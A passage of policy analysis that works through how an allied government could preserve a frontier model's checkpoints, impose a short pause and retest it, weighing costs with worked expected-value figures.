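Preserving the records is very cheap. If one copy of Kestrel's weights takes up a terabyte, a copy from each of the 63 days so far would fit on about four large hard drives. Waiting would be much harder to justify, because the developer might delete the files.

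A brief pause needs better evidence than a long one, but it can be worth more. In the earlier example, a two-week pause costs the ally $2 billion and halves a risk of losing $100 billion. At the same daily rate, a two-day pause would cost about $290 million. If the chance of danger is 5.8 per cent, an ally that immediately paused for two weeks would be about $0.9 billion better off on average. It would be about $1.8 billion better off if it paused for two days, had its institute retest the checkpoint, and continued for two weeks only after a positive result, because it would avoid the longer pause about seven times in eight.

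The more sceptical ally, which put the danger at 1.5 per cent and refused the two-week pause, should accept the two-day version because it would gain about $130 million on average. This assumes that the test takes two days and that the cost of a pause builds up evenly. If the developer's home state retaliated against even the shortest interruption, so that two days cost more than about $410 million, the sceptical ally should still refuse.

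The pause would also give the developer a reason to provide the checkpoint, because the ally could promise to restore the chips as soon as the test ended. If the developer agreed to a test while training continued, the ally could skip the pause. If the developer refused any test, the ally might extend the pause for a few days, though the developer might be refusing only to protect trade secrets.

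The steps have to fit into six weeks. The ally could order the data centre to preserve its records on the first day, and the ally's specialists could read the log before their government answers on the fifth. After a two-day pause and a retest, the government could decide on the thirty-day suspension by the eighth day, with almost five weeks of training left.

An ally may fear that agreeing to the first step commits it to all the later ones. Each measure should therefore end on a fixed date unless the ally decides to renew it. The warning government can also take each step at home first, as Britain did with its expulsions. A domestic company could preserve its logs and let inspectors test a checkpoint while the company keeps working, which would show the ally what an inspection involves.

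The sequence could also fail if the order to preserve files alerted the developer, which might then copy the weights abroad before the pause began. Where the law allows, the ally should give the data centre the order in confidence and watch for unusually large transfers. The two-day pause alone would delay Kestrel by less than a day. An ally that stopped there would have done about as much as the governments that recalled an ambassador.
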